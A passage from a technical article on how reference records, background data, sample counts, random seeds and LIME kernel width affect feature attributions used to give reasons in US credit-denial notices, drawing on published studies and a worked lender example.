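Each feature's share is the difference between the two people's values for it, multiplied by the feature's slope when the other feature is halfway between its two values. If the applicant and the reference have the same value for a feature, its share is zero, however heavily the model relies on it. For references without a missed payment, the formula makes utilisation the leading reason if the reference uses less than 12 per cent of their credit, and the missed payment the leading reason if they use more.

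Switching to Integrated Gradients would leave the lender's table unchanged. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proved that, on models made of sums and plain products of features, the two methods match for any reference, as already seen with a zero baseline. The lender's choice of reference, however, can reverse the answer.

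### Zero, average and borderline records

Zero, the usual default, is meant to carry no information, like a black image. In the lender's table, it describes a person who has drawn no credit and missed no payment, with the lowest risk score the model can give. A comparison with that person measures the distance from a perfect record, which no lender requires. Nair and colleagues describe a similar habit in lending, where analysts often set the reference at or near the best values of every feature, and they suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. In other tables, zero does not mean that something is absent. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature whose four categories are coded 0 to 3, where zero is just one of the categories.

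The closest equivalent in lending to a black-image baseline may be an applicant with no credit history. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network on home-equity credit applications and used it to score such an applicant. The network put the probability of high risk at 1.00. Because no applicant can score higher, every declined applicant's attributions against this baseline would add up to zero or to a reduction in risk, which is a strange way to explain a refusal.

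Applicants understand an average record. But Modarres and colleagues' network also rated the average candidate as high risk, with a probability of 0.59. Half the records in their data had bad outcomes, far more than a normal lender sees, so the average candidate in a real portfolio would probably look safer. It is therefore worth scoring a baseline before using it. An average can also be a record that nobody has. The midpoint between the lender's references (0.6, 0) and (0.2, 1) has 40 per cent utilisation and half a missed payment. It scores 1.9, while the two real people's scores average 1.6.

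Other researchers prefer a reference about which the model is undecided. Modarres and colleagues tried this with Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT. They drew references at random, then only from records with a predicted risk of 0.5, then only from the ten such records closest to the applicant. Explanations varied less with references at 0.5 than with random ones. They also found that, in general, changing the reference could alter an explanation as much as changing the applicant's profile. The reduced variation is weak evidence for choosing undecided references, because references that resemble each other will give similar explanations whether or not they suit the question.

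A boundary also contains many records, and choosing different ones as the reference can lead to opposite explanations. Suppose the lender approves every score up to 2.0. One person exactly on that line is the light borrower with a missed payment, (0.2, 1), and the table shows that utilisation then explains the whole gap of 3.0. Another is a person who has drawn all their credit but never missed a payment, (1.0, 0). The applicant uses less credit than that person, so utilisation gets −0.7 and the missed payment gets 3.7.

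Haug and colleagues made an early attempt to compare baselines experimentally on tabular data. They used five datasets, among them spam emails, card fraud and criminal reoffending, and four explainers, including Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For each baseline, they replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell, since a good attribution should identify the features the model relies on. No baseline was best in every case. A constant, a blurred copy of the record, a copy with added Gaussian noise and the average over training records all did reasonably well. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range and the record farthest from the one being explained did worse, perhaps because both can produce very unusual records.

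That result can rule out poor baselines, but it can't show which of the others is best. Haug and colleagues warn that the test ignores interactions between features, which are what make the lender's case difficult. They also rescaled the continuous features, which makes a zero baseline nearly the same as an average one. A noisy copy of the applicant's own record passes the test too, but few declined applicants want to know how they differ from such a copy.

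*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), a recent paper on Integrated Gradients, tries to avoid naming a reference record by specifying the model's output at the reference instead. That output gives every class equal probability, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. The procedure starts from an image and finds the shortest route from the model's prediction for that image to the uniform prediction, using a standard geometry for probability distributions. It then alters the image in small steps so that the predictions roughly follow this route, and adds up the gradients along the way. The final image is the baseline.

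Martino and Tschiatschek tested this method against ten others on six image-recognition networks. On five of them, it had the best average score for how closely the sizes of the attributions correspond to the model's confidence as parts of the image are restored. A method based on blurring did better on two scores that mainly measure how well features are ranked, perhaps because those tests also blur the image.

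The baseline still depends on the target prediction, which Martino and Tschiatschek describe as a design choice. They suggest alternatives to the uniform prediction, such as a tie between two selected classes. The final image also depends on new settings, and their results were most sensitive to a cap on the size of each step and a penalty that keeps the images smooth. If the steps stop before reaching the uniform prediction, the attributions explain the difference from the image actually reached.

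They tested only images, and the idea would transfer badly to lending. With two outcomes, the most uncertain prediction is a 50 per cent chance of default. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulated a lender that declines the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants, and those it declined had an average default probability of about 32 per cent. A reference applicant with a 50 per cent chance of default would be a worse risk than the average applicant declined. Modarres and colleagues had already remarked that a candidate on the 0.5 line has no significance in credit lending. The lender's own cutoff is significant because it separates the people who got loans from those who did not.

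### Groups of real applicants

Comparing an applicant with real people avoids oddities such as half a missed payment, but somebody must decide which people to use. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) used SHAP to explain one borrower's predicted credit risk three times, changing only the background data. The borrower had defaulted, although the model's prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important feature when the background was all customers or only those who had repaid. When the background was customers who had defaulted, the number of serious late payments and credit utilisation mattered more than income, and utilisation's contribution changed sign.

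The choice of reference group depends on who wants the explanation. The whole population suits someone who wants to know what is unusual about this borrower. In these data, it gave nearly the same explanation as the repayers did, because most customers had repaid. Woźnica and colleagues argue that a bank investigating why the model failed to predict this default should use the defaulters, to learn what made the borrower look safer than the others who defaulted. A declined applicant would have little use for that comparison and would want to be compared with people who were approved.

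Woźnica and colleagues' other example, a model of footballers' market value, shows that changing the reference group can reverse a feature's effect even when the score is not in dispute. A goalkeeper's rating of 82 for reflexes raised his predicted value compared with all players, most of whom never need the skill. The effect was smaller but still positive compared with other goalkeepers, and negative compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. A coach deciding what to train needs the last comparison, and the first would suggest that the goalkeeper's reflexes need no work.

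Background data meant to represent the whole population may also leave people out. A lender usually learns who repaid only for the loans it made, so its training data exclude people whom earlier rules turned away. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier policy had accepted 69 per cent of applicants. Those accepted had a default rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for everyone who applied. An analyst who passes the training data to SHAP as background may believe the comparison is with all applicants when it is with past customers.

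### What averaging does to the choice

The most popular answer to complaints about arbitrary baselines is to average over many of them. SHAP does this whenever the background data have more than one row. Martino and Tschiatschek review several versions for Integrated Gradients, including Expected Gradients, which averages over baselines usually drawn from the data, and methods that give more weight to more suitable baselines. Averaging is an improvement because the result no longer depends on one odd record, but it still depends on which records are in the set and how much weight each one gets.

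The lender's three references show how averaging over a set replaces the choice of one baseline with a choice of proportions. With equal weights, the average attributions are nearly equal, at 1.93 for utilisation and 1.87 for the missed payment. If the set contains two people like (0.6, 0) and one of each of the others, the averages become 1.63 and 2.18, and the missed payment is the leading reason. With two people like (0.2, 1) instead, they become 2.2 and 1.4, and utilisation leads.

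Proportions are easier to defend than single records if the question determines them. If an applicant wants to know how they differ from the people approved last year, the right reference set is those people, in the proportions in which they occur. How many of them to draw is a separate question of sampling error. The average is then exactly the number the applicant asked for. Without such a question, using all the data only leaves the decision to whoever assembled the dataset, perhaps for an unrelated purpose. Woźnica and colleagues also describe a technique for altering a dataset so that another kind of explanation changes while the data look almost the same, which somebody could use in bad faith.

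An average can also hide disagreement between the comparisons. One of the three attributes almost everything to the missed payment and another attributes everything to utilisation, yet the averages of 1.93 and 1.87 suggest that the two features share the responsibility about equally. Showing the result for each reference group takes no extra computation, because the explainer has to compute those numbers before averaging them.

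### Reasons for declining credit

Lenders in the United States face this choice routinely. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give a declined applicant specific reasons or to disclose the applicant's right to obtain them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, describes two methods for selecting reasons from a credit score. Both select the factors where the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method averages over applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other averages over all applicants. The regulation requires neither, and any method with substantially similar results to either is acceptable.

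The text remained in place after a substantial revision of Regulation B in 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the CFPB published the final rule on April 22 and it took effect on July 21. The rule removes liability for practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists the same three changes and strongly criticises them. Neither source lists a change to the selection of reasons for a denial.

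The two official methods can disagree even for a model with no interactions. Suppose the lender used r = 2u + d and approved scores up to 1.5, so that the applicant's 2.6 was too high. Suppose also that one in ten applicants has a missed payment, both overall and among people exactly at the cutoff. Those at the cutoff then have an average utilisation of 0.7. Compared with them, the applicant scores 0.2 higher because of utilisation and 0.9 higher because of missed payments. If average utilisation among all applicants is 0.3, then compared with all applicants, the differences are 1.0 for utilisation and 0.9 for missed payments. The leading reason changes from missed payments to utilisation, and both answers are acceptable under the official interpretation.

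The CFPB's comment assumes that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard, so it does not address interactions between factors. In the lender's model, 2.4 of the applicant's 5.0 belongs to no single factor. Baseline Shapley can divide that amount among the factors, but Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official text does not specifically address the kind of Shapley attribution they use.

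Their simulation measures how much the choice of passing applicants matters. They generated credit records, trained a large collection of decision trees to predict default, and set a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20 per cent. In each of five independent runs, they compared 400 declined applicants with 50 people each who had only just passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random from everyone just inside the cutoff, and in the other they chose those whom the trees most often sorted into the same final groups as the applicant, which makes them similar in the features the model uses.

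Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of the declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, while keeping the references fixed, changed it for about 7 per cent. Models built with two other widely used tree-building programs gave the same leading reason as the original model at least 94 per cent of the time. Lenders spend a lot of effort validating models, but here the choice of reference group had a much larger effect than the choice of model on what an applicant would be told.

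One applicant illustrates the mechanism. This person used 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000 and had one account at least 90 days overdue. The attributions are in log odds, a scale on which higher numbers mean a greater risk of default:

| | Random references just inside the cutoff | Similar references just inside the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation of the references | 53% | 27% |
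| References with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution to overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution to revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap to explain | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but it has the same cause as in the lender's formula, where a feature gets no share if two people have the same value for it. The random references used the same fraction of their credit as the applicant, so revolving credit dropped out of the explanation. The similar references all had overdue accounts, so much of the blame moved from those accounts to other features. The total gap hardly changed, so it gives no reason to prefer either column.

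For a legal notice, random references seem the better choice. The CFPB's comment refers to applicants at or slightly above the passing score and does not require them to resemble the applicant. Matching also removes from the explanation whatever the references were matched on, which in this simulation depended on the structure of the trees. Similar references are better for an applicant who asks why other people with overdue accounts got loans. A lender could reasonably use random references for its notices and similar ones when an applicant calls, provided it says which comparison it is making.

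Some lenders may prefer a reference that tells applicants what to change. Nair and colleagues consider the nearest point on the approval boundary, which represents the smallest change that would have led to approval, and a version that changes only the features an applicant can realistically alter. They point out that the boundary is an estimate, and that a different reference for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. The declined applicant can pay down debt but can't undo a missed payment, so the natural reference is (0.2, 1), which gives the missed payment a share of zero. But the CFPB's comment forbids leaving any principal reason for the decision out of the notice. Lenders therefore need one comparison to explain the last refusal and another to give advice about the next application.

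### Records that no applicant could have

Even with a well-chosen baseline, an explanation method can run the model on applicants who could not exist. To compare two real applicants, baseline Shapley builds hybrids with some values from each. If a hybrid takes its credit limit from one person, its balance from the other and its utilisation from either, the utilisation will not equal the balance divided by the limit. The model still returns a score, though its training data contained no such record. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by grouping limit, balance and utilisation into one block and replacing them together. They did not check whether combinations across blocks were plausible, and a block's share does not show whether a high balance or a low limit was responsible.

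The conditional method averages only over real records that match the applicant on the known features. This seems to avoid the problem, but it adds another setting, which is how close two values must be to count as a match. Exact matches are rare when features are continuous, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of an applicant's values is unique in the data, all features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but when they tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on a diabetes dataset, they got different attributions. Their model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional method still gave those features credit.

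That last result matters for a denial notice because the CFPB's comment says that reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. Replacing values with those from a reference record never gives credit to an unused feature, since changing that feature's value doesn't change the score. For denial notices, creating an occasional odd hybrid is a smaller problem than citing a factor the system didn't score.

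Conditional comparisons work well for a different purpose, measuring what a feature reveals about risk once the lender knows everything else. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of applicants whose other details imply a 10 per cent chance of default. If learning about their revolving credit raises that to 20 per cent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log odds. For the applicant in the table above, this measure was 2.01 for overdue accounts and 1.05 for revolving credit. Those numbers don't settle which set of passing applicants was right. Sudjianto and Burakov say they are not reasons for a refusal, because they describe the risk of default in a population and involve no comparison with anybody who passed.

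References close to the applicant also make impossible hybrids less likely, because the values being mixed are already similar. But closer references leave fewer differences to explain. If the lender wants to compare the applicant with ordinary approved customers, it has to accept some implausible hybrids. It can limit the problem by grouping features that depend on each other and checking whether the hybrids resemble real applications.

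## Choosing how many samples to draw

Once the lender has decided which comparison to make, the sample count is easier to justify than the earlier settings. Those settings, such as the background population and LIME's kernel width, define the quantity being estimated. More samples bring the estimate closer to that quantity, whether or not anyone would call it the correct explanation. The lender can also estimate the remaining error without knowing the quantity's true value, by rerunning the explainer with different samples and checking how much the estimates vary.

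This works only if the estimates scatter around the target. Covert and Lee (2021) tested that for Kernel SHAP in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They explained one income prediction 250 times and found that nearly all of the average squared error came from scatter (variance) rather than bias, a consistent error in one direction. They also built a provably unbiased variant and proved that its variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of sampled feature subsets. That kind of proof is difficult for the standard version, but in their experiments its variance also fell as 1/n, and it needed far fewer samples than the unbiased variant.

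Users whose models have eleven or fewer features don't need to sample subsets, because Kernel SHAP's default sample count is enough to cover every subset. With twenty features there are more than a million subsets, so a general-purpose explainer has to sample.

### When to stop sampling subsets

Covert and Lee propose to stop when

$$\max_i \mathrm{sd}(\hat\phi_i)\;<\;t\,\Bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\Bigr)$$

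where sd(φ̂ᵢ) is the standard deviation of the estimated attribution for feature i, meaning roughly how much it would change from run to run. The bracket is the spread between the largest and smallest attributions, and t is a small threshold such as 0.01. Comparing the error with the spread lets the same threshold serve a model that predicts probabilities and one that predicts house prices.

The same quantities give a forecast of the cost. Because variance falls as 1/n, cutting the standard deviation to a fifth takes 25 times as many samples. Suppose a pilot run with 1,000 subsets has a largest standard deviation equal to 0.05 of the spread, and the user wants 0.01:

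$$n = 1{,}000\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.01}\right)^2 = 25{,}000$$

Accepting 0.02 would reduce the number of samples from 25,000 to 6,250. The forecast is worth comparing with the total number of subsets before starting. A model with fourteen features has only 16,384 subsets, so scoring all of them would take less computation than drawing 25,000 and would leave no error from sampling subsets. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high and improved as samples accumulated.

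The rule's accuracy depends on the estimate of the standard deviation. For the standard version, Covert and Lee compute several small independent estimates along the way, measure their variance, and scale it down to the full sample. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, could not get this to work reliably and found it occasionally badly wrong. Bootstrapping, which redraws at random from the subsets already scored and refits the regression each time, gave about the same answers as a formula based on the regression itself. Bootstrapping seems the safer choice because it needs no further runs of the model.

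The R package shapr uses the bootstrap to estimate the standard deviation of each attribution. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe its stopping rule in *shapr*. For each explained record, the software divides the largest standard deviation by the spread of the attributions, and it stops sampling when the median of these ratios falls below a threshold t. Their example explains predicted bicycle rentals on 146 days using seven features, which form 128 subsets. After 40 subsets, the attribution to temperature on one day was −550 rentals with a standard deviation of 493, so its sign was still somewhat uncertain. With t set to 0.02, the software stopped after 90 subsets, when the median ratio was 0.019.

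Even when the median is below the threshold, almost half the records can be above it. That may be acceptable for an overview of many days, but a lender that owes each declined applicant an explanation should apply the rule to each applicant separately.

Two techniques reduce the number of samples needed without changing the values being estimated. Covert and Lee pair every sampled subset of features with its complement, the features left out, which cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average across four datasets. Goldwasser and Hooker also run the same subsets through a simple approximation of the model whose Shapley values they can calculate separately. They use the difference between the sampled and calculated values for the approximation to correct the main estimate. This reduced the variance by as much as 90 per cent, equivalent to drawing ten times as many samples.

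### Credible intervals for LIME and SHAP

LIME's altered copies cause the same kind of error. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that use Bayesian weighted regression. They give each coefficient a 95 per cent credible interval, a range that contains the target with 95 per cent probability if the statistical assumptions hold. One example in the paper explains a prediction of whether a defendant will be rearrested. With 100 copies, the intervals overlap too much to show which feature is most important, but 2,000 copies are enough to make it clear.

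They also derived a formula for the number of further copies needed after a pilot of S copies:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,\bigl(W/z\bigr)^2}-S$$

Here s² is the weighted squared error of the linear fit in the pilot, π̄ is the average weight of the copies, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. W is half the width of the interval, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. The 4 appears because a switch that is on half the time has a variance of one quarter. If the pilot has 200 copies, with s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.02 needs about 1,340 more copies, and one of ±0.01 needs about 5,950 more.

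A poor linear fit raises s², so records where the model is strongly curved need more copies. For images of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues found that the number needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision they tried and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. LIME's default of 5,000 is therefore more than some records need and too few for others.

To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the value from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91 to 97 per cent of the time across thirteen test sets. On the two tables of personal data, BayesSHAP's intervals contained it only 88 and 90 per cent of the time, so they missed about twice as often as they should have. Both methods' intervals describe only sampling error. An interval can be very narrow around a coefficient from a linear model that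 fits badly, and it shifts if the user changes the kernel width.

Choosing the copies well can save some of the cost. Slack and colleagues score the copies whose outputs the current fit predicts with the least certainty. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) point out in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* that this ignores how close a candidate copy is to the record. Their method, EAGLE, picks the copies with the largest value of

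$$\pi(z)\;z^{\top}Vz$$

where π(z) is the copy's closeness weight and V describes the current uncertainty about the coefficients. A copy scores highly if it is near the record and tests a combination of features that earlier copies left uncertain.

EAGLE needed 310 to 390 copies to reduce the uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. On German credit data, the average overlap between the top five features in repeated runs was 0.775, compared with 0.645 for ordinary LIME. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67 on this measure, so many pairs of runs still differed by at least one feature.

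The saving matters mainly when the model is slow or expensive to run. On the rearrest data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds to choose and score 500 copies, while LIME took 0.11 seconds. LIME could score tens of thousands of random copies in the time EAGLE needs. The rule for drawing copies also helps define the target, so favouring informative copies can change the target when the model isn't linear near the record. Slack and colleagues looked for such a shift with their own method and found none. Chugh and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee for EAGLE, but it assumes a linear model with random noise.

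### The background data are a sample too

A SHAP explanation can meet the stopping rule and still be far from its target. The rule measures only the error from sampling subsets, not the error from using a small background dataset, which remains even when the explainer scores every subset.

In the lender's model, this can change the reasons given in a notice. Suppose everyone in the intended comparison group uses 20 per cent of their credit and one in ten has a missed payment. The declined applicant's shares were 2.1 for utilisation and 2.5 for the missed payment against a reference with a clean record, and 3.0 and 0 against one with a missed payment. Averaged over the whole group, the shares are 2.19 and 2.25, so the missed payment is narrowly the leading reason.

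The lender draws 100 people from this group. The typical error in the missed payment's share is only 0.075, about 3 per cent. But if the draw includes twelve or more people with a missed payment, utilisation becomes the leading reason, which happens in about 30 per cent of draws. With 1,600 people, utilisation leads in about 1 per cent of draws.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on real data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They used four datasets and five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, with 100 background records, the number common in SHAP's own tutorials. One seed controls how the model is trained, and another controls which background records the explainer draws. Changing only the second seed shows how much explanations of the same model vary, and changing only the first shows how much they vary between retrained models.

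Five background seeds give ten pairs of runs for each record. For each pair, Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between the two lists of numbers and checked whether the top features were the same. The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the most changes in the top three features when the background records were drawn at random.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature |
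|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

For 68 per cent of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, the five runs did not all have the same leading feature. Yet the distances between the lists of numbers almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues set.

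That contrast is partly a result of the thresholds. The distance threshold is about 0.125 for ten features. It comes from a formula for the typical distance between two explanations that each divide a fixed total of 0.4 among the features at random. On this dataset, typical distances between a run and the result from the full training data were below 0.01, so almost no run could have exceeded the threshold. For the top three, any change in membership counted. The percentages in the table are more useful evidence because they show how often a reader would have seen different reasons.

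Explanations usually varied more when the predicted probability was near one half, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, feature rankings were sometimes less stable for confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features may have small, nearly equal attributions in these cases, so that a slight error reorders them.

Retraining the model with a new seed generally changed explanations more on the two small datasets, while redrawing the background changed them more on the two large ones. A lender explaining a past refusal can keep the training seed fixed, because one particular model made that decision. Variation between retrained models matters for general conclusions about what predicts default.

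### How many background records to use

The advice to use about 100 records was already in doubt before the 2026 study. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and drew 100 background samples at each size, from 100 to 1,000 records. Increasing the size from 100 to 1,000 records reduced the variance of most features' attributions by roughly a factor of ten or more, much as the 1/n rule predicts. But a measure of whether neighbouring features kept the same order rose only from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings. Features in the middle of the ranking changed places most.

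Yuan and colleagues ranked features by their total importance over more than 13,000 patients, which averages out some of the error. Hwang and colleagues studied individual records, without that averaging, and separated the explainer's variation from the model's. When they enlarged the background to 1,600 records, the share of pairs with a different top three on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49 to 19 per cent. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records removed the disagreement. On German Credit, using all 790 still left different top threes in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the neural networks, because the explainer was sampling 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. More background records can't remove that error, so the lender has to check both the number of background records and the number of subsets sampled.

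Whether a larger background is practical depends on how many people need explanations. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce explanations for 9,000 borrowers with 100 background records, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the background, so 1,600 records would take about two and a half minutes per borrower and all 36,000 training records about an hour. Two and a half minutes is acceptable for explaining one declined application, but the same setting would take sixteen days for all 9,000 borrowers.

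Choosing the sample more carefully does not always help. Hwang and colleagues tested the compression method of Baniecki and colleagues, which selects 100 records that together resemble the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, the method reduced the share of pairs with a different leading feature from 43 to 32 per cent, but on the two small datasets the share rose slightly.

### Why k-means summaries look more stable

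The SHAP library can also summarise the background with k-means, which sorts records into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. Explanations then hardly change between runs, but the summary is a different background and so gives a different target quantity.

The background here is the lender's three earlier references. Two have clean records and use 20 and 60 per cent of their credit, and the third has a missed payment and uses 20 per cent. Averaged over all three, the applicant's shares were 1.93 for utilisation and 1.87 for the missed payment. A single cluster centre would have 33 per cent utilisation and a third of a missed payment, but the software rounds each value to the nearest one in the data, which gives 20 per cent utilisation and no missed payment. Compared with that record alone, the shares are 2.1 for utilisation and 2.5 for the missed payment, so the missed payment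 becomes the leading reason. Rerunning the explainer would give the same two shares every time.

Hwang and colleagues found large shifts of this kind when they compared each method with a run on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the k-means explanations had a different top three in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for 100 records drawn at random. The results for neural networks differed in the same direction, but the model's output also differed slightly in some of those comparisons, so the decision tree is the cleaner test.

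A user could defend a k-means background by arguing that the cluster centres are the right people to compare with, but low variation between runs doesn't support that argument. If the user wants to compare with the whole population, the random sample represents it more closely, though its results vary more between runs.

### How precise a notice has to be

A developer who wants to know whether a feature matters at all can tolerate an error of several per cent. A notice that lists the main reasons for a refusal must include the right features, and even a small error can change which ones appear. Whether it does depends on how the error compares with the gap between the last reason listed and the first one left out. If the notice also ranks its reasons, the gaps between the listed reasons matter too.

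Covert and Lee's rule uses the spread between the largest and smallest attributions, which can be much wider than these gaps. If the lender's model had ten more features with attributions near zero, making the spread about 2.25, a threshold of 0.01 would allow a standard deviation of 0.0225. If the errors in the top two attributions were independent and had that standard deviation, the two features would be ranked in the wrong order about 3 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.06 between them, and about 26 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.02.

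The lender can instead choose the sample size from the gap itself. For background records, the calculation is

$$n=\left(\frac{z\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where Δ is the gap between two features' average attributions and s is the standard deviation, across individual background records, of the difference between them. In the lender's comparison group, the difference is 0.4 in favour of the missed payment for nine people in ten and 3.0 in favour of utilisation for the tenth, which makes s about 1.02. With Δ = 0.06 and z = 2, which leaves about a 2 per cent chance of the wrong order, the lender needs roughly 1,160 records. A gap half as large would need four times as many.

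The lender should use a pilot run to estimate s and Δ, fix n from those estimates, and then draw fresh records. If it instead added records only until the order first looked clear, it would be more likely to mistake a chance gap for a real one. If two features are almost exactly tied, no practical sample size will separate them, and presenting them as equally important is more honest.

Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting several runs together. Their example is an applicant in the German data whom the model considers a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. These are the results of five runs:

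| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

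A lender that ran the explainer once could have given this applicant any of six features as a main reason. This case is extreme. Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant had no stable features, while the median applicant in the dataset had three.

They offer the four-in-five rule only as an illustration, and it is too lenient for a legal notice. A feature that reaches the top three in 70 per cent of all possible runs would pass it about half the time. Five runs are enough to reveal serious instability, but a lender that wants to show a ranking is stable needs more runs or the gap calculation above.

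### What fixing the seed achieves

Many users fix the random seed to stop explanations from varying between runs. The explainer then draws the same samples each time and returns the same numbers, with the same estimation error. If the lender's seed happens to select 14 people with missed payments out of 100, the shares are 2.23 for utilisation and 2.15 for the missed payment, and every rerun will rank utilisation first. A lender that uses the same background for all its applicants repeats the imbalance in every notice.

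An explainer can also be repeatable without a seed. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, traced Kernel SHAP's variation between runs to its random choice of subsets. The software starts with the subsets that contain or omit a single feature, moves on to those that contain or omit two, and later switches to random sampling. With fifteen features and a budget of 1,200 subsets, it includes all 240 subsets from those first two groups and draws the other 960 at random. Kelodjou and colleagues instead keep adding whole groups until the budget can't cover the next one, which leaves only 50 subsets to draw at random. With a budget of exactly 30 or 240, their method draws no subsets at random, so every run gives the same result.

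Those identical runs can still differ from the Shapley values because they leave out most of the subsets in the formula. Kelodjou and colleagues treat the version with only the first 30 subsets as a new attribution method with its own properties. That description is right, since you cannot tell by rerunning it how far its results are from the Shapley values.

Fixing the seed is still useful for record-keeping, because an auditor can then reproduce the exact numbers in a notice. The user should run the explainer twice to confirm that the seed works, because Hwang and colleagues found that the seed meant to control Kernel SHAP's choice of subsets had no effect when the budget was too small to cover them all.

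To measure accuracy, the lender has to change the seed. Five runs with 100 background records each take about as much computation as one run with 500. If the explainer scores every subset, the average of the five runs exactly equals the result of one run on all 500 records. The lender can also see how much the results vary between the five runs, and it can keep all five seeds on file for the auditor.

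## Choosing the kernel width: fidelity against stability

LIME's kernel width is a defining setting, so changing it changes the target quantity. It also affects estimation error, because a narrow kernel gives all but a few of the perturbed copies almost no weight. Most advice is therefore to choose a width that balances fidelity and stability. That balance matters when a model takes a lot of compute to run, but it can't be used to determine which width is right.

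### How many copies count

LIME draws its copies first and weights them afterwards. A copy with a weight of 0.001 takes as much computation to score as one with a weight of 1, but it barely affects the fit. Statisticians measure what remains with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

where w is the weight of each copy. If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of copies. It falls towards 1 as one copy comes to outweigh the rest.

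Suppose a table has twelve independent features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and LIME draws 5,000 altered copies of a record from a bell curve centred on it. The copies carry as much information as about 3,600 equally weighted copies at the default width of 2.6, but only about 150 at a width of 1. LIME also includes the unaltered record in the sample, with a weight of 1. At a width of 0.5, the 5,000 copies have a total weight of only about 0.01, so the fit has almost nothing to estimate a slope from.

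*s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) shows how the kernel width can change LIME's explanation of a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero, because the kernel put nearly all the weight on the record being explained. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

LIME's default regression makes this problem worse because it includes a ridge penalty, a term that pulls coefficients towards zero to steady a noisy fit. The penalty stays the same size while the copies' weights shrink with the kernel width, so at small widths it dominates the fit. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) recommends dropping the penalty because the copies lie exactly on the model's surface and so contain no random noise.

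A width also can't be interpreted without its formula. LIME's original paper divides the squared distance by the squared width, Visani and colleagues divide it by the width itself, and Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, divide it by twice the squared width. With a width of 0.3, a copy's weight drops to one half at a distance of 0.25, 0.46 and 0.35 respectively.

### A slope that changes sign

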